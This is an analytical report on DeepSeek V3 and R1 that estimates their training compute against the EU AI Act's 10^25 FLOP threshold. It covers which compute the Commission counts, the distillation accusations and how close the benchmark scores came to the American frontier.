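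In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), Nvidia's engineers report running V3's design at 368 trillion operations per second per chip, on 1,024 H100s with 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek reported 385 trillion. At Nvidia's speed, V3's pre-training would have taken about 2.8 million GPU hours, compared with the 2.66 million DeepSeek reported. The estimate rises to 3.1 million if Nvidia's figure counts comparisons with later tokens, which the model doesn't use. Zhao and colleagues say that counting them is the convention in Nvidia's Megatron software. Either way, DeepSeek was a little faster than Nvidia's team, as one might expect, since its engineers had tuned a whole cluster for this one model.

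Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B allow a similar comparison. Interconnects gives 30.8 million GPU hours for that model, which works out at about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. Llama is easier to train efficiently, because it has no experts to spread across machines, but DeepSeek had the advantage of 8-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI found DeepSeek's reported hours "if anything high", and thought the puzzle was why training had needed so many. It attributed them to communication between chips, because most of the experts that process a token are on other chips. It calculated that the outgoing transfers in the forward pass alone would take 11 days if they all went over the network between machines. With the return transfers and the backward pass, the total could exceed the 55 days of the entire run. DeepSeek avoided most of this delay by sending data while the chips were calculating,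 and by steering tokens towards experts that were close together.

Nvidia's engineers describe the same difficulty. They found that the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's arithmetic took less than half of V3's running time, compared with about 70% for Llama 3.1 405B. If DeepSeek had invented a low number of GPU hours, the implied efficiency would probably be suspiciously high, but it is ordinary.

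The scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* came close to DeepSeek's figures, but they are a weaker check than this suggests because two errors largely cancel. The paper counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total. It also assumes that most of the training used texts of 32,000 tokens, which makes the total too high because pre-training used much shorter texts. With both errors corrected, the formulas give about 247 billion operations per token, very close to Zhao and colleagues' 250 billion, and a total of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The arithmetic is therefore sound, but it relies on DeepSeek's own token count.

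The paper independently estimates the number of tokens using a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. For 671 billion parameters, the rule gives 13.4 trillion tokens, near DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion. But researchers derived the rule from models that use all their parameters on every token. V3 uses only 37 billion per token, which would give 0.74 trillion training tokens, so the match is weak evidence for DeepSeek's figure. Meta's use of 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 is better evidence that the figure is normal for the period.

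### Was V3 too good for its compute?

Others doubted the figure because V3's test results seemed too good for so little compute. In response, Epoch AI compared V3 with Llama 3 70B, which did much worse on benchmarks even though Meta trained it with about twice as much compute. Epoch AI attributed the gap to algorithmic progress, meaning the fall over time in the compute needed for a given level of performance. Llama 3 70B lacked many of V3's design improvements. Epoch AI suspected that DeepSeek also had better data, but knew less about that.

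Amodei reached a similar view from the trend in costs. If the cost of a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year, a model that matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost a third to a quarter as much by the end of 2024. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than those models, and estimated that this difference accounted for another factor of two in cost. A cost about one-eighth as high would therefore have been "totally normal". The calculation is rough, and Amodei had an interest in presenting a competitor's achievement as routine. But he would also have gained from showing that DeepSeek's figures were false, and he didn't try to.

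### Which figures can outsiders check?

Amodei noted that outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of tokens. The same division runs through the rest of the figures:

| Figure | DeepSeek's value | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Total and active parameters | 671 billion and 37 billion | Yes, from the released model |
| Arithmetic per training token | about 250 billion operations | Yes, from the model's design |
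| Speed per chip | 385 trillion operations per second | Roughly, by running the same design on similar chips, as Nvidia did |
| Training tokens for V3 | 14.8 trillion | No |
| GPU hours for V3 | 2.788 million | Only against the number of tokens |
| GPU hours for R1 | 147,000 | Only against the training steps DeepSeek described |
| Chips used for V3 | 2,048 H800s | No, though the software design suggests H800s |
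| Price per GPU hour | $2 | It is an assumption, not a measurement |

The checks are good at catching inconsistent figures. If DeepSeek had understated only the tokens, the reported hours would be too long for the reported amount of training. If it had understated only the hours, the chips would seem to have run implausibly fast. But if it had reduced both by the same factor, the figures would still pass every test in the table.

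### How large would a false figure have to be?

V3 would have exceeded 10^25 FLOP only if DeepSeek had understated its training compute by a factor of about 2.5, or 3 by the simple formula. To do that much computation in the reported chip-hours, each chip would have had to perform more than 1,000 trillion operations per second, nearly three times what Nvidia's engineers achieved. DeepSeek would therefore have had to falsify its token count, its chip-hours and the daily throughput it published.

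DeepSeek also had little time for a run at the EU threshold. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the knowledge in V3's base model ends in July 2024. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December, about 148 days after the end of that month. Such a run would have taken about 146 days on 2,048 chips, not counting the extension to longer texts and the post-training. DeepSeek could have started training before it had collected all its data, or it could have used more chips, which is the only way a hidden fleet could affect the FLOP count. Amodei dated the training to November and December, which fits a run of less than two months.

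DeepSeek had a motive to understate its training compute. Interconnects pointed out that a Chinese company facing export controls would want to say it can build strong models with less compute. But a company that wants to hide its training compute can publish nothing about it, as OpenAI does. DeepSeek instead released the model and a detailed account that competitors could test.

None of the critics named here has alleged an understatement of this size. Hassabis treated the published cost as the real cost of the final run, as did Patel and colleagues, and Interconnects disputed only how people used it. Wang made a claim about chips and gave no figure for training. Amodei came closest, writing in a footnote that one "can't be completely sure" of the $6 million because the token count could not be verified. Epoch AI wrote that there was "no evidence" of underreporting.

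The training hours reported for R1 could be even further off without bringing the total to 10^25 FLOP. If V3's total of 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP is right, R1's additional training would have needed about 4.4 million GPU hours at the speed of V3's pre-training to reach that threshold, or 30 times what DeepSeek reported. Even at the chips' theoretical 8-bit peak, it would have needed almost six times the reported hours.

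If DeepSeek had understated V3's training compute by a factor of three, the true figure would be about 10^25 FLOP, which would change V3's position under EU law. Its efficiency would still be puzzling, because it would have used only about a quarter of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which it generally outperformed.

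## What did the figures leave out, and would the law count it?

DeepSeek's totals for V3 and R1 cover the training of the two models but not the research behind them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes from its costs "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, engineers train a model with and without some feature to see how much it helps. The totals also leave out the training of other models whose outputs DeepSeek used as training data.

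The European Commission's counting rules would add very little of the omitted compute, so V3 and R1 would stay at about 40% of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They would reach it only if the law also counted a large amount of unpublished research or the training of another company's model.

### What the Commission counts

The threshold in the AI Act applies to the "cumulative" compute used to train a model. Under Recital 111, this includes work meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission told companies to "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". For models without systemic risk, it gave a narrower definition that counts only compute that directly contributes to changes in the model's parameters. A company checking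 whether its model has crossed the 10^25 threshold has to use the wider definition.

The Commission then listed what to include and what a company may leave out. Most of the items on its list have a counterpart in DeepSeek's work:

| Type of compute | Counted? | Example from DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | V3's 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer reuses | Yes | V3's base model, the starting point for R1 |
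| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Wrong answers that DeepSeek threw away while making R1's fine-tuning data |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Answers from OpenAI's models on public web pages |
| Training a "parent" model used in distillation | No | The R1-series model that helped to produce V3's training data |
| Training reward models, which grade answers | No | The models that graded R1's answers for helpfulness and safety |
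| Research that helps only by teaching people something | No | V3's ablation experiments |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | R1's benchmark tests |

The European Commission notes that its guidelines are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The court could read Recital 111 more broadly than the Commission does, because companies run experiments to make their next model more capable. But the recital's three examples are all steps in making one particular model, which supports the Commission's reading.

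### Experiments and failed runs

DeepSeek published enough detail to estimate the compute for 13 of its experimental runs. The usual formula of 6 × active parameters × tokens gives:

| Experiment | Runs | Active parameters | Tokens per run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting an extra token, small model | 2 | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Predicting an extra token, large model | 2 | 20.9 billion | 0.54 trillion | 1.4 × 10^23 |
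| New way of balancing the experts' workload, small model | 2 | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| New way of balancing the experts' workload, large model | 2 | 20.9 billion | 0.58 trillion | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| 8-bit against 16-bit arithmetic, small model | 2 | about 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| 8-bit against 16-bit arithmetic, large model | 2 | about 20.9 billion | 0.9 trillion | 2.3 × 10^23 |
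| A coarser 8-bit method, which failed | 1 | about 2.4 billion | 0.3 trillion | 4 × 10^21 |
| Total | 13 | | | 6.3 × 10^23 |

The experiments in the table total about a fifth of V3's compute by the same formula. DeepSeek gave only the overall sizes of the models it used to test 8-bit arithmetic. Those sizes match the models in the other experiments, so they are assumed to have the same number of active parameters. The total is too high if DeepSeek used one run in several comparisons. It is more likely to be too low as a measure of all the experiments, because companies tend to publish the ones that support their final design. DeepSeek also mentioned experiments on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters but didn't give the number of tokens.

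The only failure in the table is a small model whose training became unstable when DeepSeek tried a simpler way of storing numbers in 8 bits. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of V3 and repeat work during pre-training, so the final run included no discarded training that a regulator would have to decide whether to count.

For R1, DeepSeek first tried its methods on a model with 30 billion parameters, using A100 chips. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the results were promising enough for it to move to the full-sized model. It didn't say how many trials it ran or how long they took, but one can estimate the size of a trial. Suppose DeepSeek repeated the whole of R1-Zero's training on the smaller model, with 5.3 million answers of 10,000 tokens each. (Epoch AI's estimate of the average length was 4,000.) Each token takes about 10 operations per parameter: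 2 to write it, 2 to compare the result with an older copy of the model, and 6 to update the parameters. This comes to

10 × 30 billion × 5.3 million × 10,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

Ten full trials would therefore add about 4% to V3's compute, and less if the smaller model was also a mixture-of-experts.

The Commission would exclude all of these experiments. Its guidelines exempt compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and they give exploratory research and failed experiments in generating synthetic data as examples. But when DeepSeek generated several answers to a question and kept only the correct ones, the compute used for the wrong answers also counts, because DeepSeek had to generate them to find the correct ones. None of this compute would count if DeepSeek had abandoned the whole data set.

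There is a good reason for leaving out research. Once DeepSeek published its method for 8-bit training, any company could use it without repeating the experiments. If the law counted experiments, DeepSeek would have a higher total than a company that copied its method, even if they trained identical models. The usual estimates for Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4 also leave out experiments, so excluding them for V3 makes the comparison fairer.

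### Final runs as a share of research spending

Most companies don't publish their experiments in even this much detail, but a few have disclosed what they spend on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, compared the cost of companies' final training runs with everything they spent on compute for research and development:

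| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese AI companies, disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The figure for OpenAI is an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each released model and converted them to dollars, assuming a range of chip efficiencies and prices of $1.50 to $3 per GPU hour. They matched each spending period with models released about three months later, since companies pay for training before they release the model.

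The MiniMax figure is the least certain, because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one model, Hailuo 02, whose compute had to be guessed. Without the Hailuo models, training's share of research spending drops to about 12%. That is a lower bound, since the research spending still includes work on Hailuo.

If the same shares applied to DeepSeek, the 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and R1 would imply a total of 1.8 × 10^25 at MiniMax's share and 4.3 × 10^25 at OpenAI's, both above the EU threshold. These totals are probably too high, because the shares are of spending, and a dollar spent on experiments tends to buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on final runs. Chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail and engineers stop to fix bugs. If DeepSeek's experiments used the chips half as efficiently as its final runs did, the totals would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.3 × 10^25. At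 MiniMax's share, DeepSeek would stay below the threshold only if its experiments were less than about 42% as efficient as its final runs.

DeepSeek also may not resemble these companies. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders and run fewer experiments, which would raise the share it spends on final runs. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. DeepSeek was behind the American leaders in 2024, but it developed much of V3's design itself, which takes experiments. The shares are also hard to apply to V3 alone, because they cover all of a company's models over a year. DeepSeek released other models in 2024, and some of its research served those or later ones.

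To bring the total to 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek would have needed about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP of experiments, nine times the compute in its published experiments. At V3's training speed, this would have taken 4.3 million GPU hours, or about three months on V3's 2,048 chips. DeepSeek probably had far more chips than that. It seems more likely than not that all the research behind V3 and R1 took over 10^25 FLOP, but no published figure shows it.

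### Data from DeepSeek's own models

V3 and R1 each helped to train the other. R1 is a descendant of V3's base model, but DeepSeek had already used an internal R1-series model to make training data for V3, a month before it released R1. The two projects fit together roughly like this:

1. DeepSeek pre-trained V3's base model on web pages and e-books.
2. It trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, partly on answers from the internal R1 model.
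3. The expert models wrote reasoning examples for V3. An older model, V2.5, wrote the examples for creative writing, role-play and simple questions. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on all 1.5 million examples, then used reinforcement learning to produce V3.
4. It trained R1-Zero from the same base model. It selected correct, readable answers from R1-Zero and had V3 tidy them up.
5. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of these examples and applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model wrote about 600,000 reasoning examples, and V3 judged whether some of the answers were correct.
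6. It added about 200,000 other examples, some of them from V3's fine-tuning data. It then went back to the base model once more, fine-tuned it on the full set and used reinforcement learning to produce R1.

Adding up the compute for each model separately would count some of it more than once. DeepSeek did not specify whether the internal R1 model also came from V3's base. If it did, someone might count the base's 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP three times: once for R1 itself, once for V3 because it supplied data to R1, and once for the internal model because it supplied data to V3. The total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, although DeepSeek pre-trained the base only once.

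The solution is to count each computation once, no matter how many models it contributed to, and the European Commission's rules have this effect. R1 started from the base model's weights, so the pre-training counts towards R1. When a model is distilled from a parent, the parent's training doesn't count towards the student, even if the two are the same model. The Commission also treats everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as stages of the same model, so V3 and R1 are probably legally one model with one compute total.

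The law would treat R1 differently if another company had made it from V3. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and turning V3 into R1 took about 5%.

The Commission does count the compute used to generate the data. DeepSeek reported 5,000 GPU hours for creating R1's fine-tuning data. The reasoning examples contain about 4 billion tokens, so each GPU had to produce about 225 usable tokens a second. DeepSeek's GPUs could probably produce well over 1,000, so the reported hours could also cover several discarded attempts per example. At the speed of V3's pre-training, 5,000 GPU hours is at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP.

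DeepSeek gave no separate figure for the compute used to create V3's fine-tuning data. That data had nearly twice as many examples as R1's. If the computing time rose in proportion, creating it took about 9,300 GPU-hours, or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about a third of one percent of V3's total.

Training the models that generated the data took more compute. DeepSeek reported only 5,000 GPU hours for V3's entire post-training, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero, so the V3 figure can't include training an R1-series model on a similar scale. If DeepSeek trained the internal model separately from the versions it later released, and used as much compute as it did for them, that training would add about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission would leave this out because the internal model was a parent model. It might leave out R1-Zero for the same reason, since R1 was trained on R1-Zero's answers but didn't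 start from its weights.

V2.5 was also a parent. It had 21 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on less text than V3, so by the usual formula its training took less than 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is the most a broader rule could add from any known DeepSeek model.

### Other companies' models

Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation. In late January 2025, shortly after R1 came out, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but it did not publish that evidence.

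In Fortune, Nolan (2025) explained how DeepSeek could have used answers from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to train its own. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version that December. It hid o1's full reasoning from users, but the step-by-step answers might have been enough to help train a competitor. Nolan also noted that OpenAI would find it hard to prove what had happened without access to DeepSeek's internal data.

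DeepSeek responded in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, published with a long supplement after peer review at Nature. Reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to clarify what kinds of data it used, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The company wrote that V3's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It admitted that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from those models indirectly. But it said it "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" in the final phase of pre-training.

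This denial covers only pre-training. The more serious suspicion is that DeepSeek used o1's answers for fine-tuning. DeepSeek described its fine-tuning data in some detail and named its own models and human annotators as the sources. For one step, however, it said only that "an LLM" rewrote examples in a more conversational style. This was probably V3, which DeepSeek named for similar work, but the paper doesn't identify the model.

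The best evidence that DeepSeek could produce strong reasoning without copying o1 is R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it without example answers, using only automatic checks of whether each answer was correct and in the right format. Its score on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. The base model had already seen many worked solutions on the web, but its data ended in July 2024, two months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. If that date is right, any OpenAI answers in the data came from older models.

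None of this rules out copying at a later stage, and outsiders can't inspect the data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* calls DeepSeek's disclosure of its training data opaque. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it obtains proprietary data from outside suppliers under contract. The company did not explain how this fits with its description of V3's pre-training data, though the licensed material could be e-books or data for other models.

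Even if OpenAI was right, the effect on R1's legal total would be tiny. The web pages were public, so the Commission wouldn't count the compute used to write the answers on them. For answers that DeepSeek obtained privately, the Commission would count only the operations needed to generate them. If all 805,000 of R1's fine-tuning examples came from a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, generating them at 2 operations per parameter for each token would take about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or about a thousandth of V3's pre-training compute.

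The accusations of 2026 mostly concern later models. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling its Claude models. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, and that DeepSeek collected fewer. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. These accusations came more than a year after R1's release, so they are at best indirect evidence about how DeepSeek trained V3 and R1.

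They also add little to the compute totals of DeepSeek's later models. If DeepSeek had collected as many exchanges as MiniMax, each as long as one of R1's fine-tuning examples, generating them with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6% of V4-Pro's compute. For V4-Pro, a bigger question is how to count the specialist models that DeepSeek trained to teach it. The Commission exempts their training, but V4-Pro probably crossed the threshold narrowly even without it.

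Models sometimes identify themselves as a competitor's product, which is a popular but weak kind of evidence for distillation. Denain and Wu note that Z.ai's GLM-5 often calls itself Claude, but they consider this very weak evidence because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web. The same would apply to a DeepSeek model that claimed to be ChatGPT.

### Should a teacher's compute count towards the student?

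The argument for counting the teacher's compute is that a student can gain abilities that would have taken much more compute to develop from scratch. DeepSeek tested this by fine-tuning V2.5 on data from its R1-series models. V2.5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and the additional training was negligible compared with V2.5's pre-training. Exempting the teacher also creates a loophole, because a company could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, keep it private and release a smaller student with a total below the EU threshold.

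But counting all of the teacher's compute would greatly overstate what the student gained. Even after the improvement, V2.5 scored well below R1's 97.3% on the same test. DeepSeek also used R1's fine-tuning data to train six small models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. If R1's compute counted towards each of them, even the smallest would total more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP, higher than V3's total.

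Counting the compute behind another model's answers would also raise practical problems. OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, so a company that trained on answers from OpenAI's models couldn't calculate its own total. And if answers on public web pages counted, almost any developer that trains on recent web data would have to add GPT-4's compute to its own.

As a compromise, the Commission counts the compute used to generate private data but not the compute used to train the teacher. This rule is easy to apply and avoids double counting, but it adds so little compute that the total will greatly understate the capabilities of a heavily distilled model. Adding part of the teacher's compute would require deciding how much, and there is no agreed way to do that. Testing the student's capabilities directly would be more useful, and the Commission can designate a model on that basis whatever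 its compute.

### The total under different rules

A narrow rule would count only the arithmetic that shaped the released R1's parameters. A middle rule would follow the Commission's guidelines but include R1-Zero, on the view that it belongs to the same model. A broad rule would count all computation that contributed to R1, including experiments and parent models.

| Item | Narrow (10^24 FLOP) | Middle (10^24 FLOP) | Broad, known items only (10^24 FLOP) |
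|---|---|---|---|
| V3's pre-training and extension to longer texts | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| R1's own training stages | up to 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| V3's post-training | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data for V3 and R1 | – | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| R1-Zero | – | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Published V3 experiments | – | – | 0.63 |
| Ten full trials of the 30-billion-parameter model | – | – | 0.16 |
| Internal R1 model, if separate | – | – | 0.2 |
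| V2.5 | – | – | up to 1.9 |
| Total | 4.0 | 4.1 | up to 7.0 |
| Share of the EU threshold | 40% | 41% | up to 70% |

These figures come from converting GPU hours to FLOP at the speed of V3's pre-training. Even at the chips' peak 8-bit speed, the middle total would be about half the threshold.

Even under the broad rule, the known items fall 3 × 10^24 FLOP short of 10^25. The rest would have to come from experiments that DeepSeek never published. Applying the spending shares of OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax to DeepSeek gives totals between 1.1 × 10^25 and 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which suggests that those experiments used enough compute to make up the difference. Counting the compute used to train an outside teacher model would also bring the total above 10^25, since GPT-4o alone probably took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but this would require proof that DeepSeek had used it.

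A broad rule would raise other companies' totals too. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If research took the same share of spending as it did at OpenAI in 2024, including it would bring GPT-4's total to about 2 × 10^26. V3 and R1 would then be above the current threshold, but would still have used about a fifth as much compute as GPT-4.

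## How close to the frontier were V3 and R1?

V3 was about as strong as the best Western models that answered without long reasoning, and R1 came close to o1, then the best reasoning model on the market. Neither was the most capable model in the world. By Epoch AI's scores, V3 was about six months behind the American frontier at release, and R1 about four.

### V3 against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1

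DeepSeek ran the tests in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* itself, on its rivals' models as well as its own. It reached GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet through their developers' online services, and limited every answer to 8,192 tokens. The scores are percentages of questions or tasks that each model got right:

| Benchmark | What it measures | V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
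| MMLU-Pro | Hard multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 75.9 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 73.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 51.1 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions, answered from memory | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 17.1 |
| AIME 2024 | A hard high-school mathematics competition | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
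| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming-contest problems | 40.5 | 33.4 | 36.3 | 28.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in published software | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 24.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several programming languages | 49.6 | 16.0 | 45.3 | 5.8 |

V3 beat GPT-4o on 20 of the 22 results in the report's main comparison, Claude on 16 and Llama on 21. Llama's one win was by 88.6 to 88.5 on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. These counts probably overstate V3's advantage, because DeepSeek chose the benchmarks and some of them overlap. V3 beat all three Western models on all six of the mathematics and Chinese-language tests.

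V3 beat Llama on almost every benchmark, often by a lot. This comparison matters most for compute thresholds because Meta used about ten times as much training compute as DeepSeek and published the figure.

V3 was weakest on factual knowledge in English. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly and V3 24.9%. DeepSeek attributed this to its choice of training data, which included more Chinese material. V3 led on a Chinese version of the test, with 64.8% against GPT-4o's 59.3%. GPT-4o's other win was on FRAMES, which DeepSeek used to test question answering over very long texts.

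V3's large lead in mathematics is weaker evidence of its general ability than its scores on MMLU-Pro or GPQA are. DeepSeek credited much of V3's strength in mathematics to fine-tuning data derived from its internal R1 model, so V3 was a conventional model with some of a reasoning model's training.

V3 was better than Claude at programming contest problems, which are short and self-contained. But Claude was clearly better at repairing real software, which requires finding the fault in a large existing codebase.

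DeepSeek also reported two tests of open-ended conversation, in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, judged pairs of answers. On Arena-Hard, V3 scored 85.5, Claude 85.2 and GPT-4o 80.4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, V3 led Claude by 18 points. V3 had no other lead over Claude that large outside mathematics, programming contests and Chinese, so this one may partly reflect a style of answer that the judge preferred.

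### R1 against o1

For R1, DeepSeek chose o1 as the main rival. It tested R1 itself, but it copied o1's scores from official reports because it had difficulty reaching the model from mainland China. The two sets of scores may therefore come from somewhat different test conditions. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these results, with V3's added here for comparison:

| Benchmark | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
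| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

On these four tests, R1 matched o1 only in mathematics. The 2024 AIME had 30 questions, so R1's lead was worth less than a fifth of one question, and the two models were effectively tied. R1 was a few points behind on GPQA, well behind on code editing, and even further behind on facts. DeepSeek reported that the two models were about level on other programming tests, with R1 scoring 65.9% to o1's 63.4% on LiveCodeBench and 49.2% to 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

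In the same table, R1's AIME score was twice V3's, but its Aider score was less than four points higher. R1's reasoning training, which used automatically checked problems in mathematics, coding and logic, seems to have helped a great deal with similar problems and much less with recalling facts, which a model mostly learns in pre-training.

Test questions may also have leaked into the training data, a problem known as contamination. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared strings of words with the test questions, but acknowledged that this method can't catch paraphrases and that benchmarks from before 2024 might be affected. The 2024 AIME may be affected too, because it took place early that year and V3's base model was trained on web pages up to July.

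Memorised answers probably don't explain much of the AIME result, though. At the start of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, the model solved only 15.6% of the problems, so it couldn't just recite the solutions. The rise to nearly 80% is hard to explain by half-remembered solutions, although later training might have brought some out. Contamination is also a problem for every company that trains on the web, including OpenAI.

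### How many months behind?

Several of the rival models in these comparisons were no longer new. OpenAI had released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, seven months before V3, and Meta had released Llama 3.1 in July. DeepSeek tested the original version of GPT-4o even though OpenAI had updated it in August and November. The choice of version made little difference, since all three are within 1.5 points of each other on Epoch AI's index. The version of Claude that DeepSeek tested was more recent, from October 2024.

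The frontier had also moved on to reasoning models. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024, three weeks before V3. On 20 December it announced o1's successor, o3, though the public couldn't use it until April 2025. So when R1 came out in January 2025 and roughly matched o1 in mathematics, OpenAI had already shown a better model.

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes it possible to put all these models on one scale. Epoch AI builds it by combining the results of many benchmarks, which allows comparisons even between models from different years. The scale gives the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150. Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 are:

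| Model | Date | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.1 | 126.5–133.6 |
| GPT-4o (August version) | August 2024 | 129.3 | 127.0–133.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | June 2024 | 130.0 | 127.6–135.6 |
| **V3** | December 2024 | 133.1 | 130.2–137.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | October 2024 | 134.4 | 130.6–142.5 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 136.0 | 132.9–143.1 |
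| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.7 | 133.2–142.6 |
| **R1** | January 2025 | 139.9 | 137.4–145.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.8 | 139.8–148.7 |
| o3 | Announced December 2024, on sale April 2025 | 147.3 | 144.2–154.3 |

The order agrees well with DeepSeek's own tests. V3 is above GPT-4o and Llama and slightly below the newer Claude, and R1 is a little below o1. The uncertainty ranges of R1 and o1 overlap a lot, so R1 may have been as good as o1 overall. Only o1 scored higher than R1 among the models publicly available the day R1 came out.

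To turn scores into months, Epoch AI looks for the last leading American model that a Chinese model had equalled, treating scores within one point as equal, and measures the time since its release. By that method and the scores in the table:

- V3 had equalled the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 but not o1-preview, so it was about six months behind.
- R1 had passed o1-mini, from September 2024, but not o1, so it was about four months behind.

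The lag is shorter when counted from the day a better American model appeared. By that measure, V3 trailed by three and a half months and R1 by less than seven weeks. The longer figures are easier to compare with Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. That gap ranged from four to 14 months, so R1 was about as close as any Chinese model had come.

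R1 was much further from o3, trailing it by 7.4 points. At the frontier's average pace between the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, a gain of that size took about five months. On the May 2026 scores, the first Chinese model to pass o3 was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, 13 months after OpenAI announced o3.

Under the AI Act, V3 and R1 had high-impact capabilities if they matched the "most advanced" models. If that means the single best model, V3 fell short and R1 either narrowly missed or just qualified, depending on how one treats the uncertainty. If it means the leading handful, R1 clearly qualified and V3 was borderline. Training compute was a poor guide to which models were most capable. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 and xAI's Grok-2 are above the EU compute threshold, yet all three scored lower than V3.

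### Tests by the American government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of R1, R1's May 2025 update (R1-0528) and V3.1, but not the original V3. CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks, including private ones that developers could not have trained on.

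CAISI found that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as evidence that "American AI dominates". But the American models dated from May to August 2025, so the evaluation doesn't measure how far behind R1 was in January.

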